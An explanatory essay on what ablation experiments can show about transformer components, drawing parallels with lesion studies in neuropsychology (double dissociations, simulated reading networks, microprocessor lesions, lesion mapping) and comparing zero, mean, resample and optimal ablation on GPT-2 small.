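# Inferring what transformer components do from ablations and failures

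## Transformer components and what it means to intervene on one

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and scores every possible next word by passing numbers through thousands of small parts whose settings were learned in training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what the parts do by examining and altering them. Its simplest experiment is ablation, in which a researcher removes a part's contribution while the model runs and records what goes wrong. Neurologists reason similarly when they infer a brain region's normal function from the symptoms of patients who have lost that region.

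Suppose a researcher gives a small model an unfinished sentence about two people, and the model correctly supplies the name Mary. When the researcher switches off one part of the model, an attention head, it supplies John instead. This result alone doesn't establish that the head does name recall. The researcher would also need to show that the head carries the name itself, rather than other information that a name-carrying part depends on, and that the error comes from losing that information, rather than from an abnormal value that disrupts everything after it. The remaining parts would have to keep working as before, since otherwise they might cause some of the error, and the result would have to hold for other names and sentences.

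### The parts of a transformer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, the vector has 768 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that all later parts read from and add to. Each part multiplies the stream by a matrix of learned weights, computes something from the result, and adds a vector back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and each addition stays unless a later layer cancels it.

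GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and nothing else in the model does. A head computes a query vector at the position it is writing to, and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The match between query and key determines how much the head takes from each position. Two further matrices determine what it takes: the value matrix extracts something from the stream at the source, and the output matrix turns the result into a vector that the head adds at the destination. In symbols, the head's output at position i is

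hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ V O)

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, V and O are the value and output matrices, and the aᵢⱼ are attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Queries and keys enter this formula only through the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head looks is therefore separable from what it carries. A head could attend to the right name and carry only the fact that it is a name, or it could copy names faithfully and attend to the wrong one. Deleting the head's output deletes both functions together, so the deletion cannot tell a researcher which of them mattered.

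An MLP layer processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each of its neurons as a pattern detector with a vector attached. The neuron's input weights measure how strongly a pattern is present in the residual stream, and the layer adds the neuron's output vector to the stream in proportion. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties, so researchers also intervene on directions, which are fixed combinations of many activations (the numbers a model produces in a given run). Heads, MLP layers, neurons, weight matrices and directions are all components, meaning parts that a researcher can intervene on separately.

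At the last position, the model multiplies the final state of the stream by an unembedding matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for each of about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Because the final state is a sum, each logit is also a sum, which Ferrando and colleagues write with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. A normalisation step rescales the stream just before the unembedding, so the sum is exact only if we treat the scale factor as fixed.

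### The indirect-object prompt

Much of the work on ablation uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". "John" is the subject and has already appeared twice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on this task, filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The task can be solved by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. This gave them specific steps to look for inside the model, and they traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

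The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 15.0 and "John" 12.0, a logit difference of 3.0. Softmax makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so "Mary" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "John", whatever the other tokens score. If switching off a head changes the scores to 13.1 and 12.8, the difference falls to 0.3 and "Mary" is only about 1.35 times as probable as "John". If both scores had instead dropped by 4 points, to 11.0 and 8.0, the difference would still be 3.0. The logit difference therefore measures damage to the model's choice between the two names, but not damage that lowers both scores equally.

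The logit difference also ignores every word except the two names. Across 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56. GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time but gave it an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. Stricter scoring may explain much of the gap, since a third word can outscore both names without changing the logit difference. The choice of prompts may explain some of it. In either case, the intact model fails on some sentences, so an error after an ablation was not necessarily caused by the ablation.

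### Observing a component and intervening on it

The easiest way to study a component is to observe it without changing it. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the model's activations. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a name has occurred twice, the information is present in that layer, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but that is no evidence that the pond represents the word.

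In every pretrained model that *Refit the Probe* (2026) examined, the layer where a probe read a property best came several layers after the one where deleting the probe's direction did the most harm. This comparison needs some care, because the paper also shows that deleting one direction leaves the information recoverable from the others. But it is enough to rule out using a probe's accuracy to locate where the model depends on a property.

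Correlations can also come from a shared cause. Suppose a head is active whenever the model answers "Mary" correctly. An earlier layer that detects the repeated "John" might cause both the head's activity and the correct answer, even if the head contributes nothing to it.

To separate these cases, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats the forward pass (one run of the model from text to scores) as a causal graph. The input and all the activations are nodes, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the model uses the first to compute the second. Each node's rule is the arithmetic the network uses to compute it. A researcher intervenes on a node by replacing its rule with a fixed value, written do(Z = z′), and the model computes everything downstream as usual. This cuts the arrows into the node, so its usual inputs no longer affect it. If the researcher intervenes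 on the head and the logit difference stays at 3.0, either the correlation was misleading or another component has made up for the loss. If the difference drops, the head's activity affects the answer.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder to sort the claims a researcher can make from such an experiment. The lowest rung is associations (does A go with B?), the next is interventions (does changing A change B?), and the highest is counterfactuals (would changing A have changed B on this particular input?). Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one, and even an interventional claim has to stay close to the experiment. In the paper's example, a researcher overwrites some activations and the model's rate of refusing harmful requests changes. The researcher may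 say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but has no grounds for calling it *the* refusal mechanism or for expecting the effect on new kinds of prompt. By this standard, a researcher can report that switching off the head lowered the logit difference on the tested sentences, but would need more evidence to say that the head does name recall.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

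A component affects the answer directly, because part of what it adds to the residual stream goes straight into the final sum, and indirectly, because later components read its output and change their own in response. For example, in an intact model, a head A might add 2.0 to the logit difference Y, while a later component B, which reads A's output, adds 1.0. Without A's output, B's contribution falls to zero.

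| Run | A adds | B adds | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | |
| A removed, B held at its intact value | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 (direct effect) |
| A intact, B set to its value without A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 (indirect effect) |
| A removed, B free to respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 (total effect) |

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which can differ greatly from the direct effect. Suppose B added 2.5 instead of nothing when A was missing. The direct effect of removing A would still be −2.0, but the total effect would shrink to −0.5, and A would look unimportant. A component can also matter a great deal without having a direct effect. McGrath and colleagues note that only components at the final token position can affect the next word directly, since information at any earlier position has to pass through at least one attention head to reach the final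 one.

In the table, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect because Y is the sum of the two contributions. If Y were their product, it would start at 2.0 × 1.0 = 2.0, and removing A would have direct, indirect and total effects of −2.0 each, so the first two would not sum to the third. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that effects defined this way are guaranteed to sum to the total only in a linear model, which a transformer is not.

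Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, nonetheless found that the sum came close to the total in GPT-2, a result they call surprising. They studied gender bias by changing the text. In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure how much of such a change passes through a given head, they kept the original sentence and set only that head to the value it takes on the altered sentence. On a set of pronoun sentences, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them.

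The term "indirect effect" can mislead because papers use it in different ways. Vig and colleagues treat the head as the middle node, so its indirect effect is what passes through it on the way from text to answer. McGrath and colleagues treat the head as the starting node, like A in the table, so its indirect effect is what passes through the components after it. The second usage is the natural one for ablation.

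### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. A researcher tests for necessity by removing the component from a run that works, and for sufficiency by restoring the component's normal activity in a run that has gone wrong.

A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits and answers correctly if either works. Each circuit is sufficient but neither is necessary, so removing one at a time has no effect on the answer. If the answer required both circuits, each would be necessary but not sufficient. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and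 contexts that a researcher has tried.

Showing that a component is necessary and sufficient for a task does not establish what it computes. Suppose two models each rely on a single head for the indirect-object task. One head copies the name that occurs only once, and the other copies whichever name comes first. Both models complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If all the test sentences put the indirect object first, removing the head ruins the answer in either model and restoring it repairs the answer, so both heads appear necessary and sufficient. No further ablation on those sentences would distinguish them. Changing the opening to "When John and Mary went to the store" would, because the head that copies the unrepeated name would still give "Mary" and the other would give "John".

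A head can be necessary without handling the answer itself. In the circuit Wang and colleagues describe, some heads signal that "John" has occurred before, and this signal steers the name-copying heads away from that name. Without it, the model may well output "John" even though every name-copying head is intact. The researcher who switched off a head and saw "Mary" turn into "John" could have switched off one of these signaling heads.

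### Why a model is easier to study than a brain

Neurologists also infer function from damage, but with much poorer access to the system they study. McGrath and colleagues remark that causal analysis of a network has almost the opposite difficulties from causal analysis elsewhere. The researcher knows the causal graph exactly, down to the individual parameter, can read every activation at once, and can run long series of interventions quickly. The researcher can also delete one head's output at one token position and leave its neighbours intact, whereas a stroke destroys whatever tissue depended on the blocked artery.

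The largest advantage is that researchers can test the same model both intact and damaged. Vig and colleagues connect this to what the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe how a patient who took drug A would have responded to drug B instead, so medicine has to compare groups of different people. But a model can process the same sentence with and without the head, and any difference in the scores is the effect of the ablation.

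Joshi and colleagues are less confident, and hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Both positions seem tenable because they concern different questions. We can find out what a model would output if a head's activations took some other specified values by setting those values and running the model. But to find out what it would output if it had not detected that "John" was repeated, we would need to know which activations carry that concept and nothing else.

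Researchers usually lack that knowledge. McGrath and colleagues concede that a network's parameters have no obvious meaning and that the right unit of analysis is still unclear. Millière and Buckner add that networks spread information about one property over many components and mix several properties in one neuron. A researcher can therefore delete exactly one neuron and still remove parts of several unrelated functions, producing a mix of unrelated symptoms.

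## What brain damage can show about normal function

In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had understood speech but could say only "tan". He found damage in the left frontal lobe and argued that this area might be responsible for producing speech. Carl Wernicke later described patients with damage further back, in the temporal lobe, who could speak but not understand what others said. This contrast suggested that producing and understanding speech depend on different parts of the brain.

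Cognitive neuropsychology, which emerged as a research programme in the 1960s, uses such patterns of lost and preserved abilities to test theories of how healthy minds work. Researchers in the field have argued for decades about what they can conclude from a lesion, and most of those arguments apply equally to switching off an attention head.

### The assumptions behind the inference

We can infer how healthy people function from a patient's symptoms only if the injured brain is a normal brain with something missing. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, discusses two assumptions that the psychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out in 1986 to make this condition precise. One, the subtraction assumption, is that damage can impair or delete parts of the system but cannot add new ones, and that the surviving parts keep working as before, as far as the damage allows. A workaround does not necessarily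 violate this assumption, because the patient may only be using intact parts in a new way. But workarounds make test scores harder to interpret, because when a patient scores normally by an unusual method, the damaged part may still be essential to the usual one.

The universality assumption is that all healthy people have the same mental components, connected in the same way, though these may work better in some people than in others. Researchers need this assumption whenever they combine evidence from two patients, because otherwise the evidence from each patient might apply only to that patient's brain.

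Caramazza also concluded that researchers may average the scores of healthy people but not those of patients, even patients with the same diagnosis, because two injuries are unlikely to have removed exactly the same thing. For this reason, much of the field's evidence consists of detailed studies of single patients.

### Single and double dissociations

A single dissociation is a lesion that impairs task X and spares task Y. It does not show that X has its own dedicated part of the brain, because X may just need more of a resource that both tasks share. If X needs 60% of that resource and Y needs 30%, a lesion that leaves 50% impairs X and spares Y. In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice calls this kind of dissociation a resource artefact. He gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would propose a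 separate system for rare words, since they are simply harder to read.

When a brain injury impairs two tasks together, that is weak evidence that the tasks share a component. They might depend on separate but adjacent areas, so that most injuries damage both.

Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test in 1955, while considering evidence that damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if the same patients could still tell things apart by touch, he argued, sight might merely be the more vulnerable of two abilities that both depend on the temporal lobes. He said researchers should also look for damage elsewhere that impairs the ability to tell things apart by touch but not by sight. Teuber called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

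In the shared-resource example, a patient can do both tasks with 60% or more of the resource intact, only Y with between 30% and 60%, and neither with less than 30%. No amount of damage to the resource destroys Y alone, so a second patient who has lost Y and kept X rules out the shared-resource explanation.

Two memory patients show the method at its best. In the 1960s most psychologists believed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat six digits but could not form long-term memories of new events. This fitted the theory, because the surgery could have removed something that only long-term memory needs. Then Elizabeth Warrington described KF, a patient with a head injury who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. Shallice told her that this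 was theoretically impossible. The case was strong evidence against the theory, and psychologists moved towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

### Opposite patients with a single system

Shallice also showed that a carelessly defined double dissociation can still be a resource artefact. Suppose performance on task 2 falls linearly as damage increases, while performance on task 1 stays high at first and then drops sharply. Patient A has 70% of the resource left and patient B has 40%.

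| | Resource left | Task 1 score | Task 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 70% | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B | 40% | 20 | 40 |

Patients A and B have the same kind of damage, but B's is more severe, and B does worse than A on both task 1 and task 2. They still look like opposites, because A is better at task 1 than at task 2 and B shows the reverse.

Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each task. Patient A must do significantly better than patient B on task 1, and B must do significantly better than A on task 2. A difference in a single resource cannot produce this crossover if having more of it never makes anyone worse at a task, because the patient with more would do at least as well on both.

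Even a crossover does not prove that each task has its own module (a component that works somewhat independently of the rest). Davies describes a system with two modules that each contribute to both tasks. For example, if task 1 needs 80% of module M and 20% of module N, and task 2 needs 20% of M and 80% of N, then halving M destroys task 1 and spares task 2, and halving N does the reverse.

Shallice gives a simpler example of a double dissociation, in which there are no modules. One patient may have a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of vision and see perfectly at 9 degrees, while another is blind at 9 degrees and sees perfectly at 15. The cells that respond to the two positions are parts of one continuous map.

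### A reading network with lesions

Simulated neural networks let researchers test this reasoning on systems whose structure they knew. One early subject was deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and almost all of them also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". A natural explanation is that the visual errors come from damage to an early stage that recognises letters and the semantic errors from damage to a later stage that handles meaning, in which case a patient who makes both would need to have both kinds of damage.

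Geoffrey Hinton and Shallice tested an alternative in 1991 with a network that learned to convert the spelling of 40 short words into meanings (recounted in Plaut and Shallice's *Deep Dyslexia*, 1993). The words came from five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. The network's 28 letter units fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 meaning units. Each meaning unit stood for a feature, such as having legs or being made of metal. Another 60 clean-up units exchanged signals with the meaning units and, over several steps, moved a roughly correct pattern of features towards the exact meaning of a learned word.

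After training the network, Hinton and Shallice removed randomly chosen units or connections, or added noise to the connection weights. They repeated each lesion ten times and tested all 40 words each time. They counted an output as an answer only if it was close to the meaning of one word and clearly closer to that word than to any other. When the word was "cat", they classed the answer "cot" as a visual error, "dog" as semantic, "rat" as both, and "mug" as neither.

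Lesions produced visual, semantic and mixed errors at rates above chance everywhere in the network except in the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units. Damage near the letters led to more visual errors, and damage near the meanings led to more semantic ones. But even lesions confined to the clean-up system caused visual errors more often than chance. This is probably because words that look alike, such as "cat" and "cot", start the network in similar states, so a damaged clean-up system can let one settle into the meaning of the other. A single lesion could therefore produce both visual and semantic errors, and the type of error was only a weak guide to the location of the damage.

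When Hinton and Shallice removed all the connections from their network's meaning units to its clean-up units, the network answered only 40% of the words correctly and gave no answer to the rest. But in 91.7% of the unanswered cases, its output was closest to the right category, compared with 20% expected by chance, so the network had kept much of the information that it could no longer turn into an answer.

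Lesions to the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units left 75% of food words correct, compared with 34% in the next-best category. A neurologist who saw this in a patient might well propose a separate store of knowledge about food. But no other lesion produced the effect, and neither did the same lesion in a second network with the same design and training words but different random starting weights. A pattern found in one trained model may therefore be an accident of its training.

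### Double dissociation without modules

Plaut and Shallice then compared concrete and abstract words. Most deep dyslexics read concrete words better, but one patient, CAV, read abstract words better. This double dissociation might suggest that the brain has separate stores for concrete and abstract meanings.

The two researchers trained a network on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words and gave the concrete words more features, on the theory that they have richer meanings. Damage to the direct pathway from letters to meanings hurt abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up pathway hurt concrete words more. Yet the network had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. Because concrete words had more features, they activated the clean-up units strongly, and those units helped the network read them even after damage to the direct pathway. Abstract words got little help from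 the clean-up units, so losing those units affected them little. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut examined individual lesions and found that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit.

Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, reported apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism. They interpret these as the tails of a bell curve. If a researcher damages many copies of a network at random, most copies will get worse at two tasks by about the same amount, but a few will do much worse on one task and a few much worse on the other. A researcher who publishes only the striking cases will find double dissociations whether or not the network has separate mechanisms. Neuropsychology is prone to this problem because it relies on single patients, whom researchers often choose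 for their unusually selective symptoms.

Davies replies that such demonstrations refute a rule of logic that neuropsychologists never relied on. He points out that nobody writes papers asking what we can infer from evidence in general, as John Dunn and Kim Kirsner's well-known critical paper *What Can We Infer from Double Dissociations?* (2003) does for double dissociations. On his account, a double dissociation supports separate modules only when they are the best available explanation, and a better one can always turn up. The evidence only needs to shift support from one theory to another, as the case of KF did.

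This seems right as an account of how the inference ought to work, but the critics were objecting to a view that some researchers did hold. Davies himself quotes Teuber calling double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof", and Shallice complaining that explanations in terms of separate subsystems had come to be treated "illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference".

Chater takes a position between the two. He denies that double dissociation is a general method for discovering modules, but he argues that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, and certain types of reading network have trouble reproducing this pattern. On this view, a researcher should ask which of the specific theories proposed could explain the result.

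*Commentary on Thomas* raises the related objection that the experimenter sorts the test words into concrete and abstract, and the system may not divide its work the same way. Plaut and Shallice's network is an example. It had two pathways, and damaging them had opposite effects on average. A researcher would have been right to infer that the two lesions removed different things, but wrong to name one pathway after concrete words and the other after abstract words. Repeating each lesion many times would guard against being misled by Juola and Plunkett's bell curve, but not against misnaming the pathways.

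### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

The same mistake is easier to see in a system that engineers designed and understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The simulation reproduced 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and Jonas and Kording treated these games as the chip's three "behaviours". They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

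Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing one of the remaining transistors sometimes stopped only one game. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, that is a double dissociation, which by the usual reasoning would suggest that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor and a Space Invaders transistor. Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, and one game needs an operation that another does not. The 1,565 harmless removals also don't show that those transistors are useless, since other programs might depend on them.

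The experiment does not show that lesions are worthless. Jonas and Kording partly blame the tasks, because a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once. They think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. They also accept that removing a larger unit, such as the whole graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour, though they would not call that understanding. Whether a game starts is also a very coarse measure. A finer one, such as which calculations come out wrong, might have helped identify the adder.

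### How lesions mislead about location

In patients there are further difficulties, because nobody chooses where the damage falls and the damage affects more than the tissue it destroys.

A lesion can disturb healthy tissue elsewhere, an effect the neurologist Constantin von Monakow named diaschisis in 1914. An intact region that has lost its normal input from the damaged one may become less active or respond abnormally. After a stroke in one half of the cerebrum, for example, activity often drops in the opposite half of the cerebellum. The patient's symptoms may then come partly from a region that looks undamaged on a scan. If the symptoms fade over the following weeks, the researcher has to determine whether the distant region has recovered or another region has taken over the task.

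Damage to a connection can also look like damage to a centre. In 1892 the French neurologist Joseph Jules Dejerine described a patient who could write but could not read. The lesion had destroyed the visual area in the left half of the brain and part of the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves. The visual area in the right half still worked, but it could no longer send information about words to the intact language areas on the left, so the patient could seem to have lost a reading centre.

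The opposite error is to conclude that a region plays no part in a task because damage to it causes no symptoms. Cathy Price and Karl Friston have stressed the importance of degeneracy in the brain, where several different structures can each do the same job, so a lesion to one of them causes no symptoms. Wang and colleagues' imaginary model with two identical circuits is a similar case, although degenerate structures need not be identical or work in the same way.

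Stroke damage follows the blood vessels, so it is not random. Suppose that a task depends on area A, and that the artery supplying A also supplies area B, which has nothing to do with the task. Strokes that damage any part of A will usually damage B as well. If they damage different parts of A in different patients but always the same part of B, damage to that part of B will predict the symptoms better than damage to any single point in A.

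Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how accurately the standard method locates a function. Nobody knows the true location of a real function, so they invented functions and chose their locations. They took brain scans from 581 stroke patients, chose one small point in the brain, and labelled patients as impaired if their lesion covered it. They then ran the standard analysis, which tests every point in the brain separately for a link between damage and impairment, and measured how far its answer was from the chosen point. They did this for 90,469 points.

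The average error was 15.7 mm, enough to place a function in the wrong lobe, and its direction tended to follow the branching of the arteries. When Mah and colleagues made the invented functions depend on whole areas of the cortex, the average error was 15.9 mm.

They also simulated a disputed case, spatial neglect, in which patients ignore one side of space. In the simulation, damage to either of two areas, one frontal and one parietal, usually caused the deficit. The standard analysis instead put the centre of the critical region in the temporal lobe, in the same place where an earlier study of real patients had located neglect. The earlier study's result could therefore have arisen from damage elsewhere, though the simulation does not show that the study was wrong.

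Studying more patients would not solve the problem because, as *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* explains, the error comes from a consistent bias in the lesions. Repeating the study only entrenches it. Mah and colleagues recommend analysing the damage at all points together, to account for which areas tend to be damaged at the same time. In their simulation of neglect, this method found both true areas. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* likewise found smaller errors with methods of this kind. These methods need data from hundreds or thousands of patients, though, and Mah and colleagues caution that success with two areas does not guarantee success with more. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* still describes the point-by-point method as the most popular.

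### Which assumptions hold for a frozen transformer

Researchers normally keep a transformer's weights fixed after ablating part of it, so slow recovery does not complicate the results. A brain, however, reorganises over weeks, and Welbourne and Lambon Ralph found in a simulated reading network that relearning can change the symptoms. Right after the damage, their network showed only a slight form of a pattern typical of surface dyslexia, a reading disorder. Retraining turned that small difference into a strong dissociation. A dissociation in a patient who has had time to recover may therefore reflect the recovery as well as the injury.

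After an ablation, a frozen model's later layers respond to the changed residual stream within the same forward pass, even though the model cannot relearn. Researchers call this response self-repair when it offsets part of the ablation's effect. Unlike a patient's recovery, self-repair already affects the first measurement after the ablation.

| Assumption | In patients | In a frozen transformer |
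|---|---|---|
| Damage only subtracts | Doubtful once the brain has had time to reorganise | True of the weights, but later layers can compensate at once |
| Intact parts behave as before | Fails when diaschisis occurs | Their weights stay the same, but their inputs and outputs can change. Researchers can hold the outputs fixed to measure the difference |
| All normal systems share one architecture | Researchers have to assume it | True of exact copies of one model. Models trained separately may divide the work differently even if their layouts match |
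| The shape of the lesion does not bias the result | Fails for strokes, which follow blood vessels | Researchers choose what to remove, but one head or neuron may serve several functions |
| Lost performance means a lost centre | Fails when the lesion cuts a connection | Can fail, because attention heads carry information between positions |
| No symptom means no involvement | Fails under degeneracy | Fails if another component can do the same job |
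| Opposite symptoms mean a separate module for each task | Sometimes the best explanation, never a proof | The same, though researchers can repeat each lesion exactly and on many more tasks |

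## Removing a component and measuring the loss

To ablate a transformer component, a researcher chooses a value to replace its output, a set of inputs and a measure of performance. She runs the model on each input with and without the replacement, then averages the change in performance. On the indirect-object task, for example, she might replace one attention head's output with zeros in 1,000 sentences and find that the mean logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.9.

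The loss from removing a component means little without a comparison, because removing almost anything may do some harm. The usual control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen components of the same kind from the same layers. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, cites a demonstration in which the interpretability company Goodfire gave the language model Qwen3-32B a riddle about the film *The Lion King*, with the answer "Scar". Removing 18 selected neurons left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91, so the selected neurons mattered more to this answer than the random ones.

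Researchers also differ over what counts as damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the ablated model with the intact model's own predictions:

Δ = E[ L( f(X, a), f(X) ) ]

Here f(x) is the intact model's output on input x, f(x, a) is its output when the component's value is a, and E is the average over the inputs. L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. We could instead compare the ablated model's output with the correct answers, which sometimes gives a different result. If a component only adds noise that changes many predictions but leaves as many of them right as before, removing it counts as damage when measured by divergence, even though accuracy stays the same. Removing a component can even improve accuracy on one task, since training fits a model to all kinds of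 text and a component that helps with most of them may hurt performance on that task.

### Four replacement values

Later layers read the residual stream whatever it contains, so removing a component always means replacing its output with some other value. The table lists the four common replacements for h(x), the component's normal output on input x. It also gives the value of each replacement for a neuron whose activation is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half.

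| Ablation | Replacement value a | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | E[h(X)], the average over the inputs | 5 |
| Resample | h(X′), where X′ is another input drawn at random | 4 or 6 |
| Optimal | a* = argminₐ E[ L( f(X, a), f(X) ) ], the constant with the lowest average loss | Depends on the later layers |

None of these values depends on the input the model is currently processing, so all four remove everything the component conveyed about that particular input. Zero and 5 never occur in the intact model, while resampling uses only values that do occur but supplies the wrong one half the time.

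The mean is the best constant if the rest of the model is linear in the component's output and we measure loss as squared distance, but transformers are not linear. If a later neuron in the example fires only when the activation exceeds 5.5, the mean of 5 has exactly the same effect on it as 4 does, so mean ablation does not change the neuron's output on the half of inputs where the activation is 4.

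The optimal constant has no formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They average over 20,000 prompts separately at each token position but pool the later ones. Otherwise, if only one prompt were long enough to reach the last position, the mean there would be that prompt's own activation, and substituting it would remove nothing. They also leave the first position unchanged, because it holds the same padding token for every text and attention heads may read from it when no other token gives a strong signal.

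### Lost information and disruption

The case for optimal ablation rests on a distinction between two ways a replacement can do harm. It can remove information the model needed, which is deletion, or insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Spoofing may cause later layers to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may contradict the information from other components and produce activations unlike any that occurred in training.

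They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. To keep the numbers finite, suppose it gives the right label a probability of 99%. If the component's value carries no information, the model should give each label 50%, and the loss is 0.64. If we insert the value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label 99%, and the loss is 4.50. Resampling inserts the wrong value half the time, so its average loss is 2.25. More than two thirds of that average loss comes from inserting misleading information.

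Optimal ablation gives the lowest loss of the four methods. Let g(a) be the average loss when the replacement is the constant a. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimises g. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant, so their loss cannot be lower. Resampling draws values without regard to the current input, so its loss is an average of g over those values, which cannot be lower than the minimum of g. Since all four methods delete the same information, any loss beyond the minimum must come from spoofing.

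Li and Janson measured this excess in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, removing each attention head and MLP layer in turn. They used counterfactual ablation as a reference, which replaces a component's output with its value on the same sentence with different names. Because only the names change, this method causes fewer contradictions, and they regard it as the best of the earlier measures.

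| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation could be avoided without giving the model any more information about the sentence. The last column matters more for finding important components. It shows that the ranking from zero ablation agrees with the reference much less well than the other rankings do. Inflating every loss by the same factor would leave the ranking correct, so zero ablation must inflate some losses more than others.

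Li and Janson also tested whole sets of components by removing every connection outside a proposed circuit. Under the older methods, a search algorithm found circuits that were smaller than the one Wang and colleagues had traced by hand and had 84–85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, arguing that the hand-traced circuit probably contains the parts that matter. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the hand-traced circuit is correct, which ablation is supposed to test.

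Optimal ablation may not remove all spoofing, because a component that always conveys something definite may have no value that later layers treat as "no information". It can also understate a component's importance, because gradient descent could find a constant that restores the model's behaviour through a route the intact model never uses. Li and Janson concede this but think it unlikely on complex tasks, because a model that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

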